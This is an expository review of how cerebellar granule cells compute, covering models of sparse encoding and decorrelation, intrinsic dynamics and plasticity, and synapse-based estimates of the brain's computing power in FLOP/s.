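High dimensionality doesn't guarantee that granule cells pass on all the information the mossy fibres carry. *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* (Billings, Piasini and colleagues, 2014) examined how well networks with different numbers of inputs per granule cell could make activity sparser while keeping the information in it.

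Billings and colleagues measured the densities of granule cells and glomeruli in rats and found 2.9 granule cells per rosette. They then built a three-dimensional model of a ball of tissue 80 micrometres across, with 176 rosettes and 509 granule cells. Each granule cell connected to randomly chosen rosettes about 15 micrometres away. With four dendrites per cell, each rosette contacted about 12 granule cells. They also give a figure of about 20 rosettes per mossy fibre, which would make the expansion about 60 granule cells per fibre (20 × 12 / 4), compared with 2.9 per rosette.

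Calculating the information directly was impractical, so the researchers first simplified the network. Each mossy fibre and granule cell was either on or off, and connections did not depend on distance. The network had to distinguish a billion random input patterns, which takes 29.9 bits of information. A billion is roughly the number of 30-millisecond periods in a year, which they took as the lifespan of a small wild rodent. They called the encoding lossless if the granule cells kept more than 99% of those bits.

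With one input per granule cell, the network preserved the information over a wide range of activity, but the granule cells were exactly as active as the mossy fibres. More inputs and a high threshold made granule cell activity sparser, but past a certain point the network began to lose information.

The binomial distribution shows why. Suppose 30% of the mossy fibres are active and a granule cell fires when at least three quarters of its inputs are active. With four inputs, about 8% of granule cells fire, or 43 of the 509. With 20 inputs, a cell needs 15 of them to be active, which happens about four times in 100,000. In at least 97% of patterns, no granule cell in the ball would fire, so those patterns would all give a Purkinje cell the same input. If 80% of the mossy fibres are active, the 20-input network does transmit the information, but about 80% of its granule cells also fire.

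With this fixed threshold, networks with two or three inputs per cell preserved the information and made activity sparser over the widest range of mossy fibre activity. Billings and colleagues then raised the threshold as mossy fibre activity increased, as Golgi cells might do. With a moderate rise, every network transmitted nearly all the information, but about half the granule cells were active. A steeper rise made activity sparse, but networks with more than five inputs per cell lost information at intermediate activity levels. Four inputs worked particularly well with the steeper rise.

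To test whether the simplifications mattered, the researchers added spiking cells based on recordings to the three-dimensional network. Active mossy fibres fired randomly at 80 spikes a second on average and inactive ones at 10. The model included fast and slow excitatory currents, synapses whose strength changed during a burst, and steady inhibition. When the researchers varied the number of inputs, they kept the total excitation per cell the same. They used a classifier to identify which of 1,024 input patterns had produced the granule cell spikes in a 30-millisecond window. Networks with two to seven inputs gave the best balance, and four again did particularly well.

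Anatomists find the same range, two to seven inputs per cell, in mammals. But Billings and colleagues required sparse activity as well as preserved information. Without that requirement, the relay with one input per cell would have been good enough. Their case for several inputs therefore depends on the case for sparse activity, which imaging studies have called into question.

Their evidence on inhibition also differs from Marr's account. They cite recordings in which steady inhibition made up 98% of the inhibitory charge reaching granule cells. Adding a modest amount of inhibition that followed mossy fibre activity improved networks with three to five inputs per granule cell. Golgi cells could therefore still adjust the threshold as Marr proposed, but the threshold would already be high.

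### When the inputs are correlated

Mossy fibres that end near each other often carry related signals. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* (Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver, 2017) tests whether a small number of inputs is still best when neighbouring rosettes tend to be active together. It uses nearly the same model of a ball of tissue, but replaces the goal of sparse activity with a test of learning.

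A simple decoder, representing a Purkinje cell, learned to sort 640 patterns into ten random classes from either the mossy fibre activity or the granule cell activity. Learning speed was the inverse of the number of training rounds needed to bring the error below a set level. A granule cell with four inputs had a threshold of three and output the amount by which the sum of its inputs exceeded that threshold.

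With correlated inputs, the decoder learned up to eight times as fast from granule cells with two to five inputs each as it did directly from the mossy fibres. With 16 inputs per cell, it learned more slowly than it did without granule cells. Even if each cell's inputs were drawn at random from all of the roughly 180 rosettes in the ball, two cells with 16 inputs each would share 1.4 rosettes on average, compared with 0.09 for two cells with four inputs each.

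To measure the effect of this sharing, Cayco-Gajic and colleagues calculated how much of a population's variation lies along its longest direction. For N cells, their population correlation is

[N / (N − 1)] × [√λmax / Σ√λᵢ − 1/N],

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. It is 0 when the variation is equal in every direction and 1 when all the cells are identical. The two cells with a correlation of 0.5 in the earlier example have a population correlation of 0.27.

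In networks with few inputs per cell, granule cells often had a lower population correlation than the mossy fibres driving them. This never happened when the researchers removed the threshold. As in the simplified calculation, adding up shared inputs creates correlations and the threshold weakens them. Beyond about nine inputs per cell, the threshold could no longer offset the correlations created by sharing.

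The study's most persuasive experiment isolated the effect of correlation. The researchers swapped each granule cell's activity between patterns until the population correlation matched that of the mossy fibres. This left each cell's average activity and variance, and the population's sparseness, unchanged. The decoder then learned quickly even for densely wired networks. By comparing learning before and after the swaps, they found that correlation alone could make learning up to 20 times slower in densely wired networks, and that decorrelation could make it up to four times faster in sparsely wired ones.

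Sparse activity mattered much less. As the inputs became more correlated, granule cells became less sparse relative to the mossy fibres, yet their advantage in learning speed grew. Very high thresholds made learning worse because they left too little variation for the decoder to use. The benefit of few inputs therefore does not depend on Marr's requirement that no more than 5% of granule cells be active, so this argument for few inputs is better than the one from lossless sparse encoding.

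A spiking version of the model showed the same pattern, with learning up to four times as fast. This would be difficult to confirm directly in an animal, because the researchers could not detect the decorrelation from the average correlation between pairs of cells. When the inputs were strongly correlated, they had to include more than half of the cells in the network to detect it.

Cayco-Gajic and colleagues cite two genetic manipulations as experimental support. One blocked the output of 90% of granule cells and the other lowered the cells' firing threshold. Both impaired the consolidation of motor learning. These results fit the models, but neither manipulation changed the number of inputs per cell. Comparisons between species and brain regions provide better evidence for the argument about input number. Granule cells have had few dendrites since the first fish. The equivalent cells average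 three inputs in the electrosensory lobe of electric fish and have two or three in the dorsal cochlear nucleus, an early stage of hearing. Together with the fly's seven, these numbers suggest a shared solution to the same problem, although limits on space or energy could also have favoured small cells.

### What the models assume

All three arguments require a threshold or something similar. Without one, extra granule cells do not help, as the simulation by Sanger and colleagues showed, and the best number of inputs in the simplified calculation would be one. *Beyond synaptic plasticity* proposes instead that a granule cell's firing rate is a linear function of the sum or average of its strongest inputs, but acknowledges that this is contentious. If this were right, four inputs would need another explanation.

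The assumption of random wiring determines how often cells share inputs. *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells* reports that real wiring is not entirely random. Dorrell and Latham (2026), in *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression*, calculate that such structure makes some tasks easier to learn than others. More sharing than chance predicts would lower the dimensionalities in the table. That alone would not favour cells with many inputs, since they already share more.

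The assumption that input weights are fixed matters most for the finding by Litwin-Kumar and colleagues, which reverses when a teaching signal tunes the inputs. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (2025) suggests that climbing fibres and chemical signals might influence learning at the inputs to granule cells, directly or indirectly. To overturn the argument, evidence would have to show that errors in the task guide changes at these synapses closely enough for a cell to benefit from having many more inputs to choose from. Showing only that the synapses can change would not be enough.

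The tasks are probably the least realistic part. Random patterns with random labels are useful for testing how well a network can separate arbitrary inputs, but an animal learning to reach for food usually needs similar movements in similar situations. Xie and colleagues tested networks on smooth functions of three variables, with the total number of connections fixed at 10,000. The best number of inputs per granule cell was small for every function they tried, although smoother functions favoured denser activity.

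Sparse wiring worked well if each mossy fibre responded to a random mixture of the three variables, but much worse if each fibre carried only one. In that case, a granule cell with four equally weighted inputs can combine the variables in only 15 ways (for example, two inputs from the first variable and one from each of the others), and adding more granule cells would only produce more copies of those 15. The case for four inputs therefore depends partly on how varied the signals are before they reach the granule cells.

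### How much each cell has to do

The on-off model and the model of learning speed both treat granule cells as simple units, which were enough to produce each study's main result. The spiking versions added slow currents, synapses that change during a burst and realistic noise. They needed much more computation, and a small number of inputs still worked best.

As in Marr and Albus's theory, the benefit comes from having many cells with different sets of inputs. In the simplified calculation, 200,000 granule cells recode 7,000 independent signals into population activity with about 34,000 dimensions, or about one dimension for every six cells. More elaborate processing of the four inputs within each cell might add more, but none of these models requires it.

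The models could not have revealed any separate processing in the dendrites, because even the spiking models treat the cell body and dendrites as a single electrical compartment. They also count only how many spikes each granule cell fires in 30 milliseconds, which leaves out any information in the exact timing of those spikes.

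## The case that each cell does more than sum and threshold

The simple unit's output depends only on its current inputs, so the same four inputs always give the same result. In the laboratory, how strongly a granule cell fires can also depend on what its inputs did a few milliseconds or a full second earlier, and lasting changes at its synapses can alter its response for much longer. Two groups of physiologists, led by Egidio D'Angelo in Pavia and Stefan Hallermann in Leipzig, have made most of the case that this matters.

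One way to judge how much a mechanism adds is to count state variables, the numbers a model has to store and update because the cell's future behaviour depends on them. A unit that only sums and thresholds has none, while the simplest spiking model has one, the voltage, which rises with each input and leaks away within several milliseconds. A cell whose response depends on more of its past needs more variables. A difference between two cells doesn't in itself make either more complicated. If one cell tires quickly and its neighbour slowly, a model can use the same equations for both with different constants.

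### What a memory would be good for

Suppose an animal hears a two-second tone and has to blink just before the tone ends. If the mossy fibres fire steadily throughout the tone and granule cells only sum and threshold their inputs, every granule cell fires steadily too. A weighted sum of steady signals is also steady, so the Purkinje cell cannot time the blink.

Now suppose one granule cell slows from 40 spikes a second to 20 during the tone, while another speeds up from 40 to 60. The difference between their rates grows from 0 to 40, and a Purkinje cell could use it to tell how much time has passed. Inhibition through basket and stellate cells makes the subtraction possible. Masahiko Fujita used this idea in his 1982 theory of the cerebellum as an adaptive filter. In the theory, the granular layer turns each input into many signals with different time courses, and the Purkinje cell learns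 how to weight them.

The need for signals with different time courses is probably the best reason to propose that granule cells have a memory, but those time courses could arise elsewhere. Mossy fibres may already carry changing rates, and Golgi cells may add delays. *Computational models of neurotransmission at cerebellar synapses*, a review from Pavia, Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2022), describes a model in which unipolar brush cells fire late in response to mossy fibre input. The case therefore depends on evidence about what granule cells themselves do.

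### Bursting and resonance

D'Angelo's group reported in *Theta-frequency bursting and resonance in cerebellar granule cells* (2001) that rat granule cells can fire rhythmic bursts of spikes 3 to 12 times a second, a range called theta. The cells also resonate, meaning they respond more strongly to input that rises and falls at a certain frequency than to slower or faster input. When the researchers injected a current cycling about once every two seconds, one cell fired at 45 spikes a second within each burst. The rate rose to 66 at eight cycles a second and fell to 50 at 14. With faster cycles, the cell fired once per cycle or not at all.

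The group traced both effects to a potassium current that builds up slowly while the cell is active. Potassium currents pull the voltage down, so this one ends each burst and delays the next. When input rises slowly, the current has time to build up and oppose it, but when input rises faster, the cell can fire first. Very fast input has little effect because the membrane takes time to charge, so the cell responds most strongly to frequencies in between. A persistent sodium current amplifies the response.

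Gandolfi, Lombardo and colleagues tested whether resonance also occurs with input from mossy fibres in *Theta-Frequency Resonance at the Cerebellum Input Stage Improves Spike Timing* (2013). They stimulated the fibres in rat slices with bursts of three pulses, repeated one to ten times a second. In most recordings, granule cells fired more spikes, earlier and more precisely, at five to seven bursts a second. The effect persisted when inhibition was blocked, so it did not depend on Golgi cells. Simulations suggested that two potassium currents, one stronger at low frequencies and the other at high frequencies, together opposed the input least at five to seven bursts a second.

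The same researchers blew puffs of air at the whiskers of anaesthetised rats and recorded the electrical field in the granular layer. The response was 66% larger at seven puffs a second than at one. This shows that the layer resonates in a living animal, but a field recording pools the activity of many cells. Marín, Sáez-Lara and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Efficient Neuron Models With Realistic Firing Dynamics*, note that only slice recordings had shown resonance in single granule cells, citing two studies, both from Pavia.

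Recordings from awake rats and monkeys show theta rhythms in the granular layer. However, according to *The cerebellar Golgi cell and spatiotemporal organization of granular layer activity*, simulations indicate that these rhythms require the feedback loop between granule cells and Golgi cells. The rhythms are therefore weak evidence that each granule cell resonates during behaviour.

Even if each one does, resonance may not take much to model. Marín and colleagues tried to reproduce it with a point neuron that has only two state variables, the voltage V and a slow current w:

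C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + gΔ exp[(V − Vₜ)/Δ] + I − w

τ dw/dt = a(V − E) − w

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, g its leakiness, E its resting voltage and I the input current. The exponential term makes the voltage rise rapidly near the threshold Vₜ, and Δ sets how sharply. The constant a sets how strongly the slow current w responds to voltage. After each spike, the voltage resets and w jumps by a fixed amount, then fades with time constant τ, which was between 327 and 619 milliseconds in the fitted models.

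The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sets of constants, to fit their model to the recordings. The version that best fitted the resonance data had an average error of 2.9 spikes a second over 14 measurements, which ranged from 41 to 66 spikes a second. But it fired only once a second under a steady current that made real cells fire 30 times. A compromise version fired 19 times a second and still resonated in the theta range, although it began firing in less than half the time real cells took.

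A model with two variables therefore captures resonance well and the rest of the cell's firing roughly. *On the Use of a Multimodal Optimizer for Fitting Neuron Models* reports that the resonance data came from a single granule cell and the steady-current data were averages over many, so it is hard to know how much better one model should fit both.

### Slow currents and leftover transmitter

A mossy fibre releases the transmitter glutamate, which opens two main kinds of receptor on the granule cell. AMPA receptors open and close within milliseconds. NMDA receptors stay open longer, but magnesium ions plug them when the cell is at rest and leave only when its voltage rises. A second spike that arrives soon after the first has a larger effect, because the voltage is already raised and some of the NMDA receptors are unplugged.

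Spillover also makes a granule cell's response to a spike depend on how much transmitter earlier spikes left behind. During a burst, some of the glutamate that the fibre releases drifts away to nearby receptors in the glomerulus. Many NMDA receptors lie outside the synapse and respond mainly to this drifting glutamate.

Mapelli, Boiani and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Synaptic Plasticity Tunes the Gain of Information Channels*, measured the combined effect in rat slices by stimulating mossy fibres with five-pulse bursts at rates from 10 to 500 pulses a second. The granule cells transmitted fast bursts better than slow ones, and their responses followed an S-shaped curve with an average midpoint of 78 pulses a second.

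Voltage alone would give a cell little of this sensitivity. The resistance and capacitance of these cells imply that voltage fades with a time constant of about 5.5 milliseconds. At 78 pulses a second, the pulses are 13 milliseconds apart, so only about 10% of the voltage change from one pulse would remain when the next arrived. A slower process has to carry the effect from one pulse to the next, and NMDA currents and spillover are good candidates. If the task involves telling bursts from scattered spikes, the slow currents are therefore harder to leave out of a model than resonance is.

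They matter less if the task is only to separate patterns of active fibres, because the best number of inputs stayed about the same when Billings and colleagues added them to their model. The exact strength of the effect in adults is uncertain, because the slices came from rats about three weeks old, and Masoli and colleagues report that the makeup of granule cells' NMDA receptors changes during development.

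### Controlling the gain

A neuron's gain is the slope of the curve relating its firing rate to its input rate. Inhibition can shift this curve sideways, so the cell needs more input to start firing but then responds as steeply as before. Raising the threshold, as Golgi cells do in Marr's theory, has this effect. Inhibition can also flatten the curve, so each increase in input raises the firing rate less. Mitchell and Silver (2003) found that steady inhibition controls the gain of granule cells, according to *The cerebellar Golgi cell and spatiotemporal organization of granular layer activity*.

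Rothman and colleagues (2009) linked gain control to short-term depression, in which a synapse weakens during rapid firing because it uses up transmitter faster than it can replace it. *Determinants of gain modulation enabled by short-term depression* (Bampasakis, Maex and colleagues, 2014) attributes the effect to the curved relationship that depression creates between input rate and average excitation.

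A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose each spike releases a fraction U of the available transmitter, and the synapse replaces what it has lost with time constant τ. If the fibre fires at rate f and a fraction A of the transmitter is available on average, release and recovery balance when

UfA = (1 − A) / τ, so A = 1 / (1 + Ufτ).

Average excitation is proportional to UfA, which equals Uf / (1 + Ufτ). With U = 0.4 and τ = 25 milliseconds, close to values in the Pavia models, excitation is proportional to f / (1 + f/100), so it rises quickly at low rates and levels off at high ones.

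Suppose that the cell's output is the amount by which f / (1 + f/100) exceeds a threshold of 20, where f is the input rate in spikes a second. The cell starts to fire at an input of 25 spikes a second, where the slope is 0.64. If inhibition raises the threshold to 50, it starts to fire at 100 spikes a second, where the slope is 0.25, and its maximum output falls from 80 to 50. Without depression, the slope would be 1 in both cases. Inhibition that only subtracts can therefore reduce the gain, because it moves the cell's working range to a flatter part of the curve.

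This is more than Marr's granule cell does, but a model of it may not need a memory. When input rates change slowly, the model can apply the same fixed curve to each input before adding them up. It needs a state variable for the transmitter at each synapse only when rates change about as fast as the synapse recovers. Rates do change that fast during bursts, so modeling gain control in a steadily driven cell takes less computation than modeling the response to a burst.

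Steady inhibition arrives from outside the cell and adds no state variable, but the cell's response to inhibition can depend on past activity. Brandalise, Gerber and Rossi (2012), in *Golgi Cell-Mediated Activation of Postsynaptic GABAB Receptors Induces Disinhibition*, stimulated Golgi cell axons in rat slices with ten pulses at 100 a second. Afterwards, granule cells responded less to inhibition for a time, because GABA-B receptors, a slower type on the granule cells, weakened the currents through the usual inhibitory receptors. A model would need another variable to track this.

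### Cells that slow down and cells that speed up

Physiologists used to regard granule cells as nearly identical, each firing regularly for as long as it was injected with current, but most of their tests lasted less than a second. In *Parameter tuning differentiates granule cell subtypes enriching transmission properties* (2020), Masoli, Tognolina and colleagues injected steady currents for two seconds into 63 granule cells in slices from young rats. During the first half second, firing rates changed by less than about 20%, and stronger currents raised them almost proportionally. Over the full two seconds, some rates changed by more than 80%.

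Two thirds of the cells (66.7%) slowed down or stopped, 20.6% kept a steady rate and 12.7% sped up. The researchers call these adapting, non-adapting and accelerating cells. The differences were clearest with a weak current of 10 picoamperes and mostly disappeared at 20.

For 26 cells, the researchers also stimulated the mossy fibres at a low background rate for one second, then at 100 pulses a second for a quarter of a second. Strongly adapting cells responded little to the background but passed on the burst. The other cells transmitted both, and accelerating cells could fire faster than their input when it arrived at about 20 pulses a second. A cell's response to injected current predicted much of its response to synaptic input (R² = 0.70).

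To find the mechanism, the researchers built detailed models of the cell and used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the strengths of its ion channels. They fitted the models only to the first half second of firing in a non-adapting cell. This produced more than 600 models, and they examined 150 of them. All fired regularly at first, but many later slowed, even though the fitting had not required it. The models that slowed most had the strongest calcium channels. In these models, more calcium entered with each spike and strengthened the potassium currents that delayed the next spike.

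Adjusting the known channels never made a model accelerate. Masoli and colleagues had to add TRPM4, a channel that opens when calcium builds up inside the cell and lets in current that excites it further. In separate recordings, they found a current of this kind in all 15 accelerating cells and in none of 27 others. The current appeared after about 1.3 seconds on average, and a TRPM4 blocker abolished it in all nine cells tested. This is the most convincing part of the study, because they learned from the models that a mechanism was missing and then found one in the recordings.

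Whether the cells form distinct types is less certain. The researchers divided the cells that did not accelerate into three groups with k-means, which can split even a continuous range into groups. The evidence is stronger that accelerating cells are a separate type, because only they showed the TRPM4 current. But antibody staining showed the TRPM4 protein in most granule cells, so the difference may be whether a cell's calcium reaches the level that opens the channel. If so, a cell might change type as its state changes.

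The evidence that adapting cells also have different synapses is weaker. Masoli and colleagues compared how much synapses weakened from one pulse to the next and inferred that those on strongly adapting cells release transmitter less readily. But the 93 measurements came from only nine cells, and the statistical test treated them as independent. The data also implied an average release probability of 0.43 for the strongly adapting cells, whereas the model needed about 0.1 to favour bursts as strongly as those cells did. The researchers point out that their values go as low as 0.1, but the typical synapse may have a higher release probability.

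A model of one cell needs at least one slow variable, such as the calcium level, to reproduce adaptation over two seconds, and another, for the opening of TRPM4, to reproduce acceleration. The different cell types require no further variables, since they reflect different constants in the same equations. Cells like these could provide the changing signals in the example of the two-second tone. Nobody has yet shown that they do so in a behaving animal, where a cell receives fluctuating input and inhibition instead of a constant current.

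### Cells tuned to different input rates

Hallermann's group found that granule cells also vary with depth. Straub, Witter and colleagues (2020), in *Gradients in the mammalian cerebellar cortex enable Fourier-like transformation*, recorded from 100 granule cells at three depths in slices of mouse cerebellum. Cells in the inner zone, near the white matter, needed an average of 57 picoamperes to fire, compared with 39 for cells in the outer zone, near the Purkinje cells. Inner cells also had briefer spikes and stronger potassium currents. The group found similar gradients in another part of the cerebellum and in mice about three months old, so the gradients are not just a feature of immature cells.

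To compare responses to the same input, the researchers used a dynamic clamp, in which a computer calculates the current that a synapse would produce at the cell's present voltage and an electrode injects it. The simulated mossy fibre's rate cycled between 30 and 300 spikes a second once every second. The ten inner cells responded best at input rates of around 284 spikes a second, and the seven outer cells at around 116.

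The gradient continues beyond the granule cells. Inner cells tend to send their parallel fibres through the lower part of the Purkinje cell's dendrites, near its body. These fibres are thicker and conduct about 16% faster than those near the surface. Their signals are also smoothed less on the way to the Purkinje cell's body, rising in 0.57 milliseconds compared with 1.83 for signals from fibres near the surface. High-rate input therefore reaches the Purkinje cell faster than low-rate input.

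Straub and colleagues compare this to a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. The cells' ranges overlap, a single mossy fibre cannot carry two rates at once, and a granule cell cannot separate the rates it receives from two fibres at the same time. The data also could not rule out two mixed populations of cells rather than a smooth gradient.

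They then tested whether the gradients help with learning. In a simulation, one Purkinje cell had to learn to fire at 80, then 40, then 120 spikes a second by adjusting its synapses from granule cells. With all the gradients in place, 400 granule cells matched the target as closely as 800 identical ones. The Purkinje cell also switched between rates about 30% faster.

The saving shows that variety among granule cells is useful, although it is sometimes treated as a reason to rate each cell more highly. The simulated cells were integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up inputs, leak and fire at a threshold. The benefit came from giving these cells different constants, together with differences in the speed of their axons and in the Purkinje cell's response. If 400 varied cells can do the work of 800 identical ones, variety halves the number of cells needed without making any one cell more complicated.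 The saving may change with scale, since a real Purkinje cell receives far more parallel fibres and the simulation left out the inhibitory neurons that act on it.

The rat cells recorded in Pavia began to fire at 2 to 10 picoamperes, far less than the mouse cells needed. Gandolfi and colleagues attributed resonance to a current difference of about 2 picoamperes, which would shift the voltage by 4.4 millivolts at the resistance they measured. At the resistances that Straub and colleagues measured, the shift would be only 1 to 1.6 millivolts. Differences in species, starting voltage and recording conditions could all contribute to this gap. Until someone explains it, the size of these effects in a living animal remains uncertain, even if the mechanisms are real.

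### Synapses that learn

The synapses between mossy fibres and granule cells can easily change in strength, though Marr thought they stay fixed. Mapelli and colleagues stimulated mossy fibres in rat slices with eight short bursts over about two seconds. The synaptic current then grew by an average of 29% in 6 of 16 granule cells and shrank by an average of 37% in the other ten. Physiologists call lasting increases of this kind long-term potentiation and lasting decreases long-term depression.

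Whether the synapse strengthens or weakens depends on calcium in the granule cell. According to *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures*, low levels leave the synapse unchanged, intermediate levels weaken it and high levels strengthen it. Inhibition keeps the cell's voltage and calcium down, so it favours weakening. When experimenters touched the faces of anaesthetised rats and mice, the synapses weakened if inhibition was intact and strengthened if a drug had blocked it. Nicotine, which acts on receptors for a chemical involved in attention, can also turn weakening into strengthening.

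Much of the change takes place on the mossy fibre's side of the synapse, which releases transmitter more or less readily than before. The effect depends on how fast the fibre fires, so it does more than multiply the input by a new weight. Mapelli and colleagues modelled potentiation as a rise in release probability from 0.42 to 0.63. In the depression formula above, with the same recovery time, this raises excitation by 43% when the fibre fires ten times a second, but by only 12% at 200 times a second. The stronger synapse also uses up its transmitter sooner.

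The recordings showed a change in the same direction. After potentiation, granule cells fired earlier and more precisely. The midpoint of their response curve moved to lower input rates after potentiation and to higher ones after long-term depression. But the detailed model did not reproduce all of this when only the excitatory synapses changed. Changing the inhibitory synapses too brought it closer, which suggests that the two kinds of plasticity work together. The granule cell itself can also change, with stronger NMDA currents and a greater tendency to fire.

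*Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* argues that these changes let the granular layer learn useful features before the Purkinje cell learns what to do about them. One rule that could achieve this is

Δw ∝ y(x − w),

where x is the firing rate of a mossy fibre, w is the strength of its synapse and y is the granule cell's own rate. Whenever the cell fires, each weight moves towards the current rate of its input. The weights come to match the inputs that usually accompany the cell's firing, so it responds more reliably to that combination. Stronger inhibition could meanwhile suppress responses to a familiar background.

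The review also proposes a role for plasticity that depends on signals of importance. If experience has doubled a granule cell's response to a tone, a given change in its synapse with a Purkinje cell has twice the effect. The granular layer could then store how important the tone is while the Purkinje cell stores the response to it, which would make the response easier to relearn or reverse.

Most of the direct evidence for this second proposal comes from the mushroom body, the insect structure that contains Kenyon cells. In the cerebellum, one kind of long-term learning that involves balance depends on NMDA receptors at mossy fibre synapses. The review lists as an open question whether associative learning changes what granule cells respond to, and suggests imaging granule cells and their inputs while an animal learns to associate two stimuli. If the granule cells' responses changed but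 the mossy fibres' responses did not, the learning would have happened in the granular layer.

A simple sum-and-threshold unit can have adjustable weights. A single weight can't capture the dependence on input rate, but once a model includes short-term depression, potentiation only changes one of its constants. These changes also last for minutes to days, so a model has to store them but seldom has to update them.

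### The state variables each mechanism would add

The table gives the minimum number of variables needed to represent each mechanism in a cell with four mossy fibre inputs. The detailed models use more. For instance, the one by Mapelli and colleagues uses three at each synapse just to track transmitter release.

| Mechanism | What a model has to store | Added variables | Approximate time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
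| Bursting and resonance | Slow potassium current | 1 | 300 to 600 milliseconds |
| Short-term depression | Transmitter available at each synapse | 4 | 5 to 35 milliseconds |
| NMDA currents and spillover | Slow excitation at each synapse | 4 | Tens of milliseconds |
| Adaptation | Calcium level | 1 | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Acceleration | Opening of TRPM4 channels | 1 | 1 second or more |
| Weakened response to inhibition | GABA-B activity | 1 | Brief |
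| Steady inhibition | Nothing, because it is an input | 0 | None |
| Gradients with depth | Nothing, because only constants differ | 0 | None |
| Long-term plasticity | Strength of each excitatory synapse and overall excitability | 5 | Minutes to days |

Including the voltage, this comes to 13 variables that change within seconds and five that change more slowly, not counting plasticity at inhibitory synapses. The amount of computation the fast variables require depends on how often a model has to update them.

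Few cells would need the whole list. Only about one in eight of the rat cells accelerated, and resonance and adaptation might share a slow variable. Many mechanisms can also produce simple behaviour. The granule cell in *Model cerebellar granule cells can faithfully transmit modulated firing rate signals* has nine active currents, yet it can pass on a changing firing rate faithfully. For a task that depends only on such rates, a much simpler cell might work as well. The variables for slow excitation and short-term depression are the hardest to drop, because mossy fibres fire in bursts in living animals and a cell without these variables would respond to the bursts differently.

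## The case for counting synapses instead of cells

A granule cell has only about four excitatory inputs, whereas a neuron in the cerebral cortex has thousands. Some people who estimate the brain's computing power think this difference matters far more than anything that happens inside the cell. They treat the synapse as the unit of computation and pay little attention to the number of cells. On this view, the cerebellum contributes only a minor part of the total, even though it has four fifths of the brain's neurons.

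### Why the number of inputs matters

The simplest argument for counting synapses is that a unit with more inputs needs more arithmetic. A simple unit with four inputs needs about ten operations per update, while one with 7,000 inputs needs about 14,000.

The second argument is that a cell with few synapses can store little memory, because learning changes the strengths of synapses. One study of synapse sizes estimated a minimum of 4.7 bits per synapse. At that rate, a cell with four synapses would hold about 19 bits, and one with 7,000 would hold about 33,000.

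The third argument is that the inside of the cell can add only a limited amount. Four inputs that are either on or off have only 16 possible combinations, so a table with 16 entries describes everything a granule cell could do with them at one moment, however elaborate its ion channels are. The cell can do more only if the timing or history of its inputs matters, as the physiologists in Pavia and Leipzig claim.

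*The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), a blog post, argues that the complexity of neurons can be ignored for a similar reason. Even if each neuron had five learnable settings besides its synapses, such as an adjustable threshold, they would be trivial next to thousands of synaptic weights. This is true of cortical neurons, but a granule cell has only four synapses, so five extra settings would more than double what it stores. The overall conclusion still holds, because 70 billion granule cells with nine settings each would have 630 billion in total, which is tiny compared with the number of synapses in the brain.

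### Granule cells and the average neuron

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* puts the number of synapses in the human brain at 180 to 320 trillion. It starts from a count of about 140 trillion in the neocortex, the outer layer of the cerebral hemispheres, or 7,000 for each of 20 billion neurons. The neocortex has about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. The whole brain therefore has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if they are spread in proportion to volume, and about 2.3 times as many if they are spread in proportion to energy use. The method is rough because it involves no counting outside the neocortex.

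Dividing the total number of synapses by 86 billion neurons gives an average of 2,100 to 3,700 each, which poorly describes nearly every neuron. Granule cells have about four inputs, so the other neurons would have to average more than 10,000. AI Impacts suspects that Wikipedia's figure of 700 trillion synapses came from overlooking this difference. That figure is the neocortical average of 7,000 synapses per neuron multiplied by 100 billion neurons. This assigns 490 trillion synapses to the 70 billion granule cells, which should have about 0.28 trillion.

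With four inputs each, 50 to 70 billion granule cells have 200 to 280 billion input synapses in total, which is between 0.06% and 0.16% of the synapses in the brain. Even with 110 billion granule cells, the share would be only about 0.24%.

One mossy fibre contact holds several sites where the fibre can release transmitter, so counting release sites would give a higher total. With five sites per contact (a number chosen for illustration), 70 billion granule cells would have 1.4 trillion release sites, still less than 1% of the brain's synapses. Like the extra rosettes of a single fibre, the extra sites add no new information and mainly make transmission more reliable. If each site independently has a 42% chance of releasing transmitter when a spike arrives, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.58⁵, or 93%.

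### Carlsmith's synaptic budget

The most careful version of the synaptic approach comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It measures computation in floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s. The budget for synapses is

synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike.

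Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and 1 to 100 operations per spike. The low values multiply to 10¹³ FLOP/s and the high values to 10¹⁷.

The firing rates are lower than in many earlier estimates, largely because spikes use so much energy. One analysis that Carlsmith cites found an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex. It also found that if every neuron fired 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings often show higher rates, but they may miss cells that rarely fire.

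The low figure of one operation per spike treats a spike as all or nothing, so the model only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage, without multiplying. The high figure of 100 leaves room for more detail, including an estimated 40 operations to reproduce how the current at a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith counts learning separately, along with the computation that determines whether each cell fires.

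The upper figure for synapses has the same weakness as the Wikipedia total. It matches a textbook calculation that gives each of 100 billion neurons, including granule cells, as many as 10,000 synapses. Using the AI Impacts range instead narrows the budget to between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

By this estimate, a granule cell with four inputs requires between 0.4 and 400 FLOP/s, and all 50 to 70 billion together require between 2 × 10¹⁰ and 2.8 × 10¹³. These figures assume that a synapse requires no computation when no spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second for the whole brain. The granule cells' share would stay the same, because the computation required would increase in the same way for every synapse.

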